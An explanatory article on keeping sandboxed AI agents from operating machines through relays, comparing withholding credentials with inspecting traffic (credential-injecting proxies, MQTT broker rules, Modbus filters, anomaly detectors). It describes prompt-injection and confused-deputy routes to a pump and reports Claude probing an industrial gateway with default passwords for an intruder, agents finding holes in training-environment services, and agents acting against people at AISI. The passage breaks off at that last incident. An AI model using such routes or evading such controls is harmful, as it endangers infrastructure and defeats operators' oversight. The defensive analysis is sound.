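# Withholding credentials or inspecting traffic: how to keep sandboxed AI agents from operating machines through relays

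## How an AI agent's command can reach a machine

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions to complete a task and carries them out through other software. Companies use agents to write code and browse the web, and researchers have begun to connect them to household devices and simulated factories. Since nobody can fully predict what a model will choose to do, many operators run the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. Even if the sandbox leaves the agent with no direct connection to any machine, the agent may still be able to operate one through a relay, which is a service, machine or person that passes a command from the agent towards a device.

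Operators have two main defences against this. They can use credential denial, withholding every password, key and account that the device or a relay would accept, or traffic inspection, monitoring what the agent sends and blocking commands it should not send. Whether each defence works depends on the route the command takes.

### From the sandbox to the pump

Suppose a water company has an agent write a weekly report on how much electricity its pumps use. The example is invented, but each step resembles systems that engineers have built or described. The agent reads pump data from the company's monitoring website, which staff also use to set pump speeds.

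The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent. The reporting job needs only retrieval and involves no actuation, which means making a physical device act rather than reading data from it.

The agent runs in a sandbox. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a restricted environment that blocks software from all system resources except those it is authorized to use. A sandbox may not cover every process the agent can set in motion. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the operating system enforces a boundary around the shell commands the agent runs, and the user decides which network domains those commands may reach. The agent's file tools and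 local tool servers run outside that boundary unless the user puts the whole program inside a container or virtual machine.

Traffic leaving the sandbox is called egress. The water company permits egress only to the monitoring website. Suppose the agent sends the website a request to run pump 2 at full speed, either by mistake or because of an instruction planted in a document it has read.

The website first checks the sender's credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of permission, such as a password, token, key or certificate. The agent's credential is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. The website uses the token to find an account, its record of a user and what that user may do. If the account may only read data and the website enforces that limit, it rejects the command. If whoever set up the account copied an ordinary engineer's rights, the website accepts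 the command.

The website sends a message to a message broker instead of contacting the pump directly. A broker is a server that receives messages from some clients and delivers them to others. The most common protocol for this in connected devices is MQTT, described in OASIS's *MQTT Version 5.0* (2019). A client connects to the broker and publishes a message under a label called a topic, and the broker forwards the message to the clients whose subscriptions match the topic. The website logs in to the broker with its own credential, and the agent's token is no longer used. Unless the website adds the agent's name to the message, the broker has no record that an agent was involved.

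At the pumping station, a small gateway computer has subscribed to the topic for pump 2. The gateway opened its connection to the broker from inside the station, so a firewall that blocks all incoming connections does not stop the message. The broker does not check whether full speed is sensible, because MQTT brokers pass messages on without interpreting their content. The gateway then translates the message for the industrial controller, a computer that directly operates equipment such as pumps, valves or switchgear. The translation differs from site to site. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents with access to such controllers can cause lasting physical effects, notes that the same pump command may be a named symbol on one controller and a numbered register on another.

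The controller works in a loop, reading its sensors, computing a response from its program and the operator's settings, and sending new commands to the actuators. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines actuators as the parts that act on the process itself, such as valves, breakers, switches and motors. On its next pass the controller reads the new speed setting, and the pump's motor speeds up. Getting the command from the sandbox to the motor may have taken three or more credentials, and the agent held one of them.

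A home in daily use has a similar chain. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, studied agents that control lights, switches and other devices through an MQTT broker and a bridge to the home-automation software. They used MQTT because it came with the devices. They timed 150 commands to toggle a light. Publishing to the broker took 36 milliseconds on average, and the whole sequence, including a check of the device before and after, took 117. They conclude that a person could not step in within 117 milliseconds, but that automatic monitoring could catch a command before a motorized valve finished moving, which takes one to two seconds. They cite the valve time for comparison and did not measure it on their testbed, and applying the result to a pump is a further inference. The timings suggest that human review has to happen before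 the command is sent, because there is hardly any time for it afterwards.

The chain also works when the agent doesn't know the machine's network address. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) had agents run a simulated factory in which a conveyor belt connects six workstations. Each module had a tool server, a program that offers its functions to the agent as named tools. The agent had each tool's name, description and input format, but only the tool server had the module's network address and the exact form of its commands. With two of the three ways of organizing the agents, they solved 93% of the production tasks on average. The controllers were simulated, so it is again an inference that this would work with real equipment, though Köhle and colleagues built the system so that real hardware could replace them. Hiding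 a machine's address from an agent therefore does little to stop it from operating the machine if a relay has the address and will act on the agent's requests.

### Other kinds of relay

Many devices take commands from the vendor's cloud servers, which pass on what a customer enters in an app or what a program requests. An account with the vendor can then be enough to operate the device from anywhere. Leaked credentials can also expose many devices at once. Zhan and colleagues cite the February 2026 breach of some 7,000 DJI Romo robot vacuums, in which compromised credentials gave control of machines in many places.

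Remote access for diagnostics and repairs is common at industrial field sites, according to NIST. A virtual private network, or VPN, gives a distant computer an encrypted connection into the site's own network. Remote desktop software lets a distant user control the screen and keyboard of a computer at the site, so the controller receives the command from its usual workstation. US agencies warned in August 2026 that outside contractors may have remote access to controllers whose owners do not realize the equipment is exposed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. The warning concerned human attackers who used AI to write their scripts, but the access would be the same for an agent leaving a sandbox.

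A person can also be a relay. NIST notes that in some monitoring systems the sensors are not connected to any actuator. For example, a sensor reports that a server room is too hot, and someone in the control centre turns on the spare air conditioning. Whatever supplies the reading therefore contributes to the actuation. The same guide lists false information that leads operators to take harmful actions among the incidents a site should expect. In the water company, the agent's weekly report might recommend a higher speed for pump 2, and an engineer might enter it. The agent would have used only its credential for reports, and its traffic would have contained only a report.

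### Where a defender can act

A defender can interrupt the chain at four places: the sandbox boundary, the relay, the device's own access check, and the people involved.

The agent's operator controls the sandbox boundary, so it is the easiest point on the command's path to change. The operator decides which credentials enter the sandbox and what traffic leaves it.

The relay often belongs to someone else, so the water company can limit the agent's account on its own website but cannot change the software in a vendor's cloud. A broker can help by restricting which clients may publish to which topics, as the OASIS standard recommends. The standard leaves the choice of authentication to whoever builds the system. Its security chapter also warns that clients on one broker in effect trust all the others that may publish to the same topics. The gateway at pump 2 would therefore accept a command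 from any client allowed to publish on its topic as if it came from the control room.

The device's own access check is the last barrier that software can provide. A controller may require a password or certificate, or nothing at all. Its password may still be the default set by the maker or installer, which many other devices often share. Some checks are physical. NIST advises operators to leave a controller's key switch in the "Run" position except while someone is programming it. This protects the controller's program but would not necessarily stop a new speed setting, which is ordinary data to a running program.

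People between the agent and the machine create accounts, approve requests, read reports and type in settings. An operator can give them rules for each of these tasks.

### The two defences, defined

Credential denial means ensuring that an agent neither holds nor can use a credential or account that a device or relay would accept. An agent that has never seen a password can still use it if another program logs in on the agent's behalf, as the website does with the broker. Taken literally, the definition would also stop the reporting job, because the website has to accept the agent's token before it will show any data. It is more sensible to deny only credentials that the relay accepts for actuation. A read-only account meets this standard only if the relay refuses everything except reading.

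Traffic inspection means examining the destination, content or pattern of traffic to allow, block or report it. Content is what the sender requests. Pattern includes timing and volume, such as a burst of requests at night from an agent that normally produces one report a week.

A destination allowlist, which lists the only addresses or services that outbound traffic may reach, is much simpler and doesn't require reading content. It doesn't help in the pump example, because the website is on the list and so a request for data and a request for full speed both get through. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* makes the general point that firewalls control whether a connection may exist, regardless of its purpose. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) notes that anything beyond allowing or denying a request requires access to its content,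 so encrypted traffic has to be decrypted on the way. An operator who relies on withheld credentials will normally want an allowlist too, and can use one without inspecting traffic.

Applied to pump 2, the two defences ask for different things at each place.

| Place | Credential denial | Traffic inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox boundary | No token that can change pump settings enters the sandbox | A proxy reads requests to the website and blocks changes to settings |
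| Relay | The agent's account has no control rights; only named clients may publish speed commands | The website or broker records commands and reports unusual ones |
| Device | The controller demands a credential that neither the agent nor its relays can use for this purpose | A filter in front of the controller checks each command against permitted values |
| People | Staff do not lend the agent their accounts | Staff review what the agent sends before anyone acts on it |

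A common device, the credential-injecting proxy, combines both approaches. It is a server outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to approved requests. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists four benefits: the agent never sees the credential, the operator keeps it in one secure place, the proxy can restrict which services the agent may call, and it can log every request. The first two serve credential denial, the third is what an allowlist does, and the fourth is part of inspection.

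Withholding credentials can require inspecting traffic. The proxy keeps the agent from holding the credential, but the agent still uses it each time the proxy approves a request. If the proxy attached an engineer's token to everything bound for the monitoring website, the command to pump 2 would arrive fully authorized. To attach the token to a request for data but not to that command, the proxy must examine the request, unless separate accounts or narrowly built tools already distinguish the two.

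Most practitioners appear to combine withholding credentials with inspecting traffic. Product documentation shows what vendors offer, not what companies have turned on, but the pattern is consistent. One Cloudflare release (2026) includes credential injection, traffic decryption and lists of permitted and forbidden destinations. Docker's *Credentials* describes a proxy that intercepts requests and swaps a placeholder for the real key, and Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a similar one for the company's Hermes agent. Anthropic recommends layers of control for high-security settings, and NIST has long advised industrial sites to arrange their defences so that the failure of any one does little harm.

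The dispute is over which defence to rely on when the other fails. If an engineer's token turns up in a file the agent can read, traffic inspection has to recognize the one request to run the pump at full speed among thousands of permitted requests to the same website. If instead the filter misreads the request and lets it pass, the pump keeps its old speed only if no credential within the agent's reach, whether its own or a relay's, allows the change.

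## The case for withholding credentials and accounts

People who prefer withholding credentials to inspecting traffic start with what the machine accepts. Suppose the controller at pump 2 changes the pump's speed only when a request carries an engineer's certificate. A request without the certificate fails, whether it came through the monitoring website, a vendor's cloud, a remote desktop session or a route that nobody at the water company has thought of. The company must know which credentials the controller and its relays accept and keep the agent from obtaining or using any of them, but it doesn't have to list every route or recognize a command in transit.

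This needs qualifying when a relay logs in with its own credentials, as the website does with the broker. The check that matters is then the one at the last point where the system can still identify who made the request, which for the water company is the website.

### Least privilege and capabilities

The argument applies the principle of least privilege, which says that every entity should operate with the minimal set of privileges it needs to complete its task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) words the principle this way and credits it to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The agent that writes the electricity report should be able to read pump data and do nothing else. It should also have its own rights. If it runs under an engineer's account, it has all of the engineer's rights, and so does every other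 program under that account.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary distinguishes two ways of recording who may do what. In a list-oriented system, each protected object has a list of the users who may access it. In a ticket-oriented system, each user holds unforgeable tickets, one for each object they may access. Such a ticket is a capability, and presenting it proves the holder's right to use the object it names. The water company's website is list-oriented, since it looks up the agent's account and checks what that account may do. The agent's bearer token is closer to a ticket, but anyone who copies it can use it.

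Miller and colleagues distinguish capability systems by how access can be shared. In some, a holder can duplicate a capability like a door key and give the copy to anyone. In what they call object-capability systems, a capability is a reference that the system itself maintains, and a program can pass one on only to a program it already has a capability to reach. If nothing connects the agent's side of such a system to the pump, programs on the agent's side cannot create a connection, even by cooperating. An owner can also make access revocable by handing out a forwarder, which passes messages on until the owner switches it off.

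Miller and colleagues were writing about operating systems and programming languages. Most web services accept copyable tokens, so an agent's operator can't simply adopt the object-capability model. A credential-injecting proxy is a partial substitute. Much like a forwarder, it lets the agent send requests without holding a token it could copy.

### How a credential-injecting proxy works

Without such a proxy, agents tend to run with whatever keys are on the machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source tool servers for agents, in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports on nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. An audit found 12 keys in one agent's shell configuration file. On another agent's machine, any process could read the file that held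 all of that agent's credentials.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that runs on the same computer as the sandbox but outside it. The operator stores the real key on that computer, normally in the operating system's keychain, and the agent's software inside the sandbox has a placeholder instead. When the software sends an encrypted web request, the proxy intercepts it and checks whether the destination belongs to a service for which the operator has stored a key. If so, the proxy inserts the key into the request and forwards it. The service processes it like any other authenticated request, and the agent gets the reply.

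Storing a key and approving its use are separate steps. For add-on packages that don't come with the product, the operator also has to approve the domains that may receive the key. A service might repeat the key in an error message, so for one class of keys the proxy masks any copy it recognizes in replies. Docker warns that this cannot guarantee secrecy.

Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes the same idea for sandboxes in the company's data centres. The operator writes a short program that runs outside the sandbox and attaches a secret to requests for a named host. The program can look up a different secret for each sandbox, so two agents can have different rights at the same service. If the operator replaces a secret, the next request carries the new one. The operator can also change the rules while the agent is running, for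 example to allow downloads during setup and cut off web access afterwards.

These proxies protect the key well. An agent that falls for a planted instruction cannot post the key on a public website, because it never had the key. But the proxies don't necessarily limit what the agent can do with it. Docker's approvals are for services and domains. Its documentation shows how to give the proxy a developer's GitHub token, and an agent behind that proxy can do anything on GitHub that the token allows. A stored key is also available to every sandbox on the machine unless the operator restricts it to one. Maiti acknowledges the same limit in the healthcare system, where someone who takes over an agent can use the proxy but doesn't get the keys. That proxy restricts destinations, request rates and message sizes.

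### Narrower permissions

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) is designed to limit the use of a credential as well as its disclosure. A trusted program outside the agent holds the secrets. The agent opens a session with this program and asks for permission to perform a stated action. If the operator's policy allows the action, the agent receives a reference called a handle. Jin and colleagues call the handle non-exportable because a copy is useless outside that session and connection. To use the handle, the agent submits the details of its request. The program checks that the handle has not expired or exceeded its quota, that the request is not a replay of an earlier one, and that the details fit the permission. If the request passes these checks, the program adds the secret, carries out the action and writes a log entry.

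For a web request, the permission fixes the host, path, method and form of the message. For SSH, a standard way to run commands on another computer, the trusted program runs the command itself and allows only approved commands on approved machines. Docker instead keeps the SSH private key outside the sandbox but lets software inside request signatures made with it. Jin and colleagues rejected that design because the agent would still have a powerful channel whose misuse is hard to limit.

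The CapSeal paper compares a prototype with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. In web tasks where a prompt tried to make the agent reveal its key, both of those systems leaked it in every trial and CapSeal never did. In the SSH tasks, no system leaked anything. The paper also tested whether agents could be induced to use their credentials for forbidden actions, which matters more to someone worried about an agent operating a pump. No agent did so under any of the three systems, including the two with direct access, so the test provides no evidence that CapSeal's narrow permissions prevent misuse.

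*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves permission decisions to a different machine, on the reasoning that a permission system inside the agent's own process fails when that process fails. In this design, called off-host authorization, each of the agent's tool calls goes to a gateway that checks who is asking and whether that person may make the call. Users sign their messages with a secret key, and every tool call must refer to the latest message the gateway has verified. The gateway then applies the rules for that user's role, including limits on arguments such as file paths, web addresses and recipients. The agent cannot read or change these rules.

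Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, ran each scenario five times, and counted it as attempted if the model made the dangerous call in any run. Among the models that completed all eight, the number of scenarios attempted ranged from none to five. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. Kodathala concedes that this follows directly from a policy that denies those tools to that caller. The result is still useful because it was the same for every model, so an operator doesn't have to depend on a particular model's judgement. In a smaller trial over a live connection, the gateway denied all four dangerous calls that the model made.

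The gateway governs only the calls that pass through it. In tests with two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala proposes three safeguards against this and ranks them from weakest to strongest:

- A configuration check fails if overlapping built-in tools are still enabled. It can find a bad setup but does not block anything at run time.
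- An egress lock puts the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway. A built-in tool that evades the gateway then has nowhere to act.
- A credential broker keeps all secrets on the gateway and adds them only to calls it has authorized. A tool that finds a way around the gateway can't reach any secret.

This is the clearest published statement of the view that withholding credentials is more effective than closing routes, but it is a judgement about design, and Kodathala did not compare the three safeguards in tests. The ranking also depends on the destination requiring a secret. If a controller accepts commands from anyone who can reach it, the agent needs no secret, and the egress lock is the stronger safeguard.

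Ganesan's Agent Authenticator goes further and puts the agent's keys in secure hardware, such as the security chip in a laptop. Programs can use the chip to sign something but cannot copy the key out of it. The agent has a separate key for each service. The software that launched the agent, not the model, identifies the connected service to the signing program, so an agent lured to an impostor's server has no key that works there. A person sets the limits by signing a mandate, which lists the permitted services and actions, an expiry date and the actions that need approval each time.

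The Agent Authenticator is only a design. Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements, but estimates that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two. Ganesan also notes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature, so on a developer's machine that check still depends on software rather than hardware.

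### Certificates, brokers and accounts for machines

None of these tests involved a physical device. In a short section on connected devices, Jin and colleagues propose giving each device only narrow permissions, so that an attacker who captures one can perform only that device's actions, but they did not build or test this. Any conclusion about a water company is therefore an inference from work on ordinary computer systems.

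The company could begin by giving each pumping station its own certificate. If all stations share one password, an agent that obtains it can reach all of them, much as the leaked credentials in the robot-vacuum breach gave access to thousands of homes. With separate certificates, the company can cancel one without affecting the others.

The certificates also let the message broker apply different rules to each client. The gateway at pump 2 could receive speed commands for pump 2 and publish its readings, but not issue commands to other pumps. Only the control website could publish speed commands, and the agent would have no account on the broker. These rules would stop an agent that reached the broker directly, but not a command that the website sent on the agent's behalf, because the website's credential permits it.

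Remote access calls for a second factor beyond a password. Ganesan points out that passkeys, which people use to log in with a phone or a security key, require a human gesture every time, so an autonomous program can't operate them. This is inconvenient for an agent with legitimate work to do, but it helps protect the VPN that leads to the pump controllers, because an agent that has learned an engineer's password still can't touch the engineer's security key.

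Withholding existing accounts achieves little if the agent can open a new one. On its own website, the company can turn off self-registration and have an administrator approve each account. In a vendor's cloud, the vendor decides what is required to link an account to a machine. Requiring proof of physical presence, such as pressing a button on the equipment, would keep out an agent that has only a network connection. The company also has to search for stray credentials within the agent's reach, like the exposed tokens that played a part in the 2026 OpenAI incident.

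### The failed logins at Monterrey

In January 2026, a login check on industrial equipment stopped an unidentified person who had AI assistance and was already inside the network of the municipal water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, reconstructs the attack from more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

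The intruder had broken into the utility's business network and told Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running vNode, an industrial gateway that connects control equipment to office systems and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. The intruder had not asked for industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them. Claude recognized the gateway as a valuable target, noted that logging in required a single password, and compiled a list of candidate passwords that included the vendor's defaults. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, Claude then ran two rounds of automated login attempts. All of them failed, and the intruder turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

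The attack breached the business network but did not get past the gateway's password. The AI had identified the route without the intruder's help, and the password check blocked it without having to recognize the requests as an attack. The attack was discovered later, when the security firm Gambit Security recovered material from the wider campaign in late February and brought in Dragos. Under the argument for withholding credentials, a barrier should work this way, without relying on detection.

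One case can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. The published accounts don't explain why the guesses failed. The utility may have chosen a strong password, or the list may have missed a weak one. The case also doesn't show that the intruder would have persisted, since there was other data to take. In Poland, attackers got into industrial equipment that still had default passwords. At Monterrey, a person was directing the AI from outside, so applying the result to an agent that leaves its sandbox is again an inference.

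Dragos recommends strong authentication and secure remote access, but it doesn't conclude that passwords are enough. It argues that strategies based only on prevention will work less well as AI models improve, and that operators also need to see what is happening on their industrial networks. The company sells products for that purpose, but its point is fair, because a long run of failed logins at an industrial gateway should alert someone even if the password holds.

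### The confused deputy

The main objection to withholding credentials is that an agent can misuse a credential it has never seen. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead and let it overwrite the bills.

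According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. Instead of naming an output file, the user would give the compiler a capability to write to it, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no such capability to give.

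A credential-injecting proxy has the same flaw if it attaches an engineer's token to every request for the monitoring website. An instruction planted in a document can then lead the agent to speed up pump 2, although nobody has stolen a credential and every check has worked as designed. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that web-connected agents will multiply such deputies far faster than people could, and recommends capabilities in response.

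Capabilities help less here than they did with the compiler. The agent is a deputy too, since it acts on the engineer's authority while reading text that other people wrote. Even if the agent had to choose explicitly which permission to use, a planted instruction could lead it to choose the wrong one. Miller and colleagues say that making programs select their authority lets them avoid confusion but doesn't guarantee that they will.

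Checking who is asking solves part of the problem. Kodathala reconstructed nine incidents from an earlier study of agents and compared the full gateway with a reduced version that checked arguments but not identity. The full version blocked all nine. The reduced version blocked only four, because in the other five an impostor used a tool that the real owner was allowed to use. But checking identity doesn't help when the engineer asks for a summary of a document that contains the attacker's instruction, because the latest verified message really is the engineer's. Kodathala says that only the limits on the engineer's own permissions constrain the attack in this case.

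Defenders of credential denial reply that the proxy should permit only particular actions, with limits on their values, and never hold a general token for the agent to borrow. For the reporting job, it would permit only reading pump data. For a control job, the permission might cover only pump 2, at speeds between 40% and 60%, with at most two changes an hour and an expiry date. Anything else would need a person's approval. In Ganesan's design, the approver sees a summary of the exact action on their own device, and the signature is valid only for that action.

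The best evidence for limits on values comes from banking. Kodathala ran two models on part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet planted instructions while doing ordinary tasks, and allowed payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker. Kodathala attributes this to the list of payees rather than the identity check, because the planted instruction and the real request carried the same user's identity. But the attacks failed against both models even without a defence, so the test could not show that the gateway lowered the success rate. Neither CapSeal nor aiAuthZ has tested limits on physical quantities such as speed or pressure.

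A proxy that checks a pump speed has to inspect traffic, but its task is easier than a general filter's. It receives a request for one known operation in a fixed format, checks that a number is within the permitted range, and refuses anything that doesn't fit, so it doesn't have to work out what an unfamiliar request would do.

### When the agent's job is to operate the machine

These restrictions do little to inconvenience the water company if the agent only writes reports, because the agent keeps every ability it needs. They become a problem if the company wants the agent to run the pumps, for example to move pumping to the hours when electricity is cheap. The company then can't withhold all control of the equipment and has to decide how much to permit.

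The added computing time is negligible. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command. aiAuthZ took at most 0.03 milliseconds to make a decision, not counting the network trip to the gateway.

The limits take more work because an engineer has to choose them, and a safe speed may depend on how full a tank is or whether a valve is open. A fixed range doesn't account for these conditions, and adjusting it to them requires the proxy to have trustworthy readings from the plant. Kodathala also warns that a series of individually permitted calls can add up to a harmful result. Limiting the number of changes per hour reduces that danger for a pump but doesn't remove it.

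Strict limits also block legitimate work. In the banking test, the share of ordinary tasks the models completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%, because the gateway blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee. A blocked payment can usually wait until someone adds the payee to the list. But if a limit stops a drainage pump from running faster than usual during a storm, a street could flood, so an operator needs a quick way to override the limit.

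Human approval provides the override, but it is slow. Zhan and colleagues' timings suggested that a person has to review a command before the agent sends it. A person can do that for a few changes a night but not for adjustments every second, which are better left to the controller's own program. Ganesan also expects approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests stop reading them, and says that only studies with users can show how carefully people review such prompts. If the agent asks for approval forty times a night, the reviews may still delay its work but give the company very little protection.

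The most practical arrangement is probably to let the agent change speeds freely within a narrow range and require approval outside it. The company then has to accept any change the agent might make within that range, including one prompted by instructions a stranger put in a document the agent read. A wider range means fewer approvals but also allows such a stranger to cause larger changes.

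## The case for inspecting traffic

The water company can withhold every credential that could change pump 2's speed only if it knows about all of them. Some are in its records, but others may be on a contractor's laptop, in an old configuration file or with the vendor. An agent that can open a new account can also get a credential that didn't exist when the company made its list. People who favour traffic inspection think nobody can complete such a list. They would rather put the main defence at a boundary the company owns, because everything the agent sends has to cross it, whichever credential the request carries.

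The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the US transmission grid, used similar reasoning when it required electricity companies to monitor traffic inside their control networks. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) explains that earlier rules concentrated on keeping unauthorized users out and left a gap, because trusted vendors and individuals with authorized access could still introduce a risk. FERC was thinking of people and the devices they connect, but the same gap would exist for an agent that has obtained an engineer's token.

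Inspection can also protect a device that cannot check who sent a command, and it leaves a record of what the agent did. Encryption, relays and false alarms limit what inspection can do, but an operator can depend less on any one method by layering several.

### Denying destinations by default

The outermost layer is the destination allowlist, which for the reporting job contains only the monitoring website. It works only if the agent can't bypass it. simedw, who runs agents this way in production, began with settings that direct programs to send their traffic through a proxy, but programs follow those settings only by convention and can ignore them. simedw then tried a private network with no outward route, which was better, but the agent could still reach other services on that network and on the host computer. In the final version, the firewall lets the sandbox connect only to the proxy's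 address and port, and it logs and drops everything else. Each run also gets a short-lived token, which the proxy uses to determine which websites that run may access.

The strictest allowlist is an empty one. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models in October 2026 with no internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. After an earlier incident, the company had cut most connections but kept a few for measurements, logging and authentication. It then had agents attack its training environments, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all the remaining services that gave them limited internet access. A short allowlist is therefore safer than a long one, but any service on it may have flaws.

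### Reading the requests

The proxy has to decrypt the agent's traffic to the monitoring website to tell a request for data from a request for full speed. The operator creates a private certificate authority and sets up the software in the sandbox to trust the certificates it issues. When the agent connects to the website, the proxy presents a certificate it has made in the website's name, decrypts the request and checks it. It sends acceptable requests to the real website over a second encrypted connection.

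The proxy can now apply rules to each request's type, the page it is for and the data it contains. simedw mentions blocking changes to private code repositories while allowing agents to read public ones. The water company could similarly allow only requests that fetch pump readings.

This layer takes some work to maintain. Programming languages keep their lists of trusted certificates in different places, and connections fail if the operator misses one. An agent may then turn off certificate checking in the code it writes. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and reject the proxy's, so the operator has to either do without those programs or leave their traffic uninspected.

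### A Modbus filter for pump 2

Closer to the pump, the gateway and the controller no longer exchange web traffic. Suppose they use Modbus, a common industrial protocol. A Modbus controller stores its readings and settings in numbered registers. Each request contains a unit identifier for the device, a function code for the action and, for most actions, a register address. A write request also contains the new value. Basic Modbus has no field for a user name or password, so a filter may be the only check available on this link.

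Cisco's *Software Secure Firewall Threat Defense* lists the function codes its firewall recognizes. Code 3 reads holding registers, which typically store settings. Code 6 writes one register and code 16 writes several. Suppose register 500 holds pump 2's speed in tenths of a percent, so that 550 means 55%. The company could use a read-only filter, which passes code 3 and blocks codes 6 and 16, or a filter that also permits writes setting the pump's speed between 40% and 60%.

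| Request to the controller | Function code | Read-only filter | Filter with speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read register 500 | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| Write 550 to register 500 (55% speed) | 6 | Block | Pass |
| Write 1000 to register 500 (full speed) | 6 | Block | Block |
| Write 550 to register 500 and a new value to register 501 | 16 | Block | Block, unless another rule permits the value for register 501 |

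Blocking codes 6 and 16 is not enough to make the connection read-only. Codes 5 and 15 write coils, which are single on/off values, and one of those coils might start or stop the pump. It is safer to allow a few named codes and block all the others, as an allowlist does for destinations.

A read-only filter between the gateway and the controller would also stop the company's own engineers from changing the speed, because the gateway delivers their commands and the agent's from the same address. The company could instead give the reporting system a separate connection to the controller and filter that, or it could use the version with limits.

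Filters that can check values against limits are available now. Suricata is an open-source program that matches network traffic against rules. According to its manual page *Modbus Keyword*, a rule can specify the unit, the function code, whether the request reads or writes, the register address and the value written. One example in the manual matches any attempt to write a value above 200 to register 500.

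An engineer has to know a good deal about the site to write such a rule correctly, starting with which register holds the speed. Suricata counts registers from 1, while some systems count from 0, so an engineer who copies an address from one of those systems without adding 1 will protect the wrong register. The engineer also needs the scale, because 550 might mean 55% on one pump and 550 revolutions per minute on another. If several controllers share a network address behind a bridge, the rule must also include the unit identifier, or it will apply pump 2's limits to all of them.

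Even if all of this is done correctly, the rule has the same weakness as a fixed speed limit in a credential-injecting proxy, because the write request contains nothing about the state of the plant. To tell whether a command to run the pump at 55% is safe, the filter would need readings from the valve and the tank, a record of recent commands and some model of how the pump, valve and tank affect one another. Building this would take much more engineering than blocking a function code, and somebody would have to update the model whenever the plant changed.

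### Alarms on unusual volume or timing

A request can satisfy every rule and still be suspicious, for example if permitted speed changes start arriving every ten seconds at three in the morning. The last layer compares traffic with a record of normal operation and reports deviations. This works fairly well on industrial networks because their programs tend to request the same readings from controllers at regular intervals.

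*CoFacS* (2025), a simulation of a complete factory, tests four such detectors on Modbus traffic. Two monitored the physical process, one by checking that values stayed within their usual range and the other by checking how long they stayed steady. The other two monitored the intervals between messages and their order. An extra command inserted by an attacker changed both the process and the pattern of the traffic, and all four could detect it. Not all of them reliably detected a scan, in which an attacker looks for devices and registers. A scan need not change any physical value, so a detector that only checks whether values are within range can miss it.

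*ProvICS* (2026) tested detectors trained only on normal operation against 32 attack phases. The detector that examined Modbus traffic caught 22, or 69%. One that used records of activity on the computers and controllers caught 24, and one that used physical measurements caught 17. Together they caught all 32, but they also raised false alarms in 1.40% of the 60-second periods without an attack. If they judged one period after another, that would be about 20 false alarms a day. A stricter setting lowered the rate only to 1.31% and missed three attack phases.

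The count of 32 is a little generous, because a phase counted as detected if any suspicious minute overlapped with it, even one near the end. Still, the result suggests that a company relying on network traffic alone would miss a substantial share of attacks, but could catch most of those by adding data from the machines.

*Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* (Omar, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which the function code, checksum and message length were the most useful features for recognizing Modbus attacks. Omar's first method scored only 51.8%, and Omar takes this as further evidence that the useful signal is inside the Modbus message. An earlier system that summarized whole connections reached 84.2% accuracy on the same data, but grouping messages into connections delays detection. The data came from a simulated electrical substation without the irregular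 timing and background noise of a real one. All these studies used attacks prepared by researchers, and the rates could be quite different for an AI agent that sends an unwanted command through a legitimate relay.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 an alarm on outgoing traffic stopped AI agents that were acting against real people, in an incident that involved no machinery. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates the most capable models, was testing the agents.

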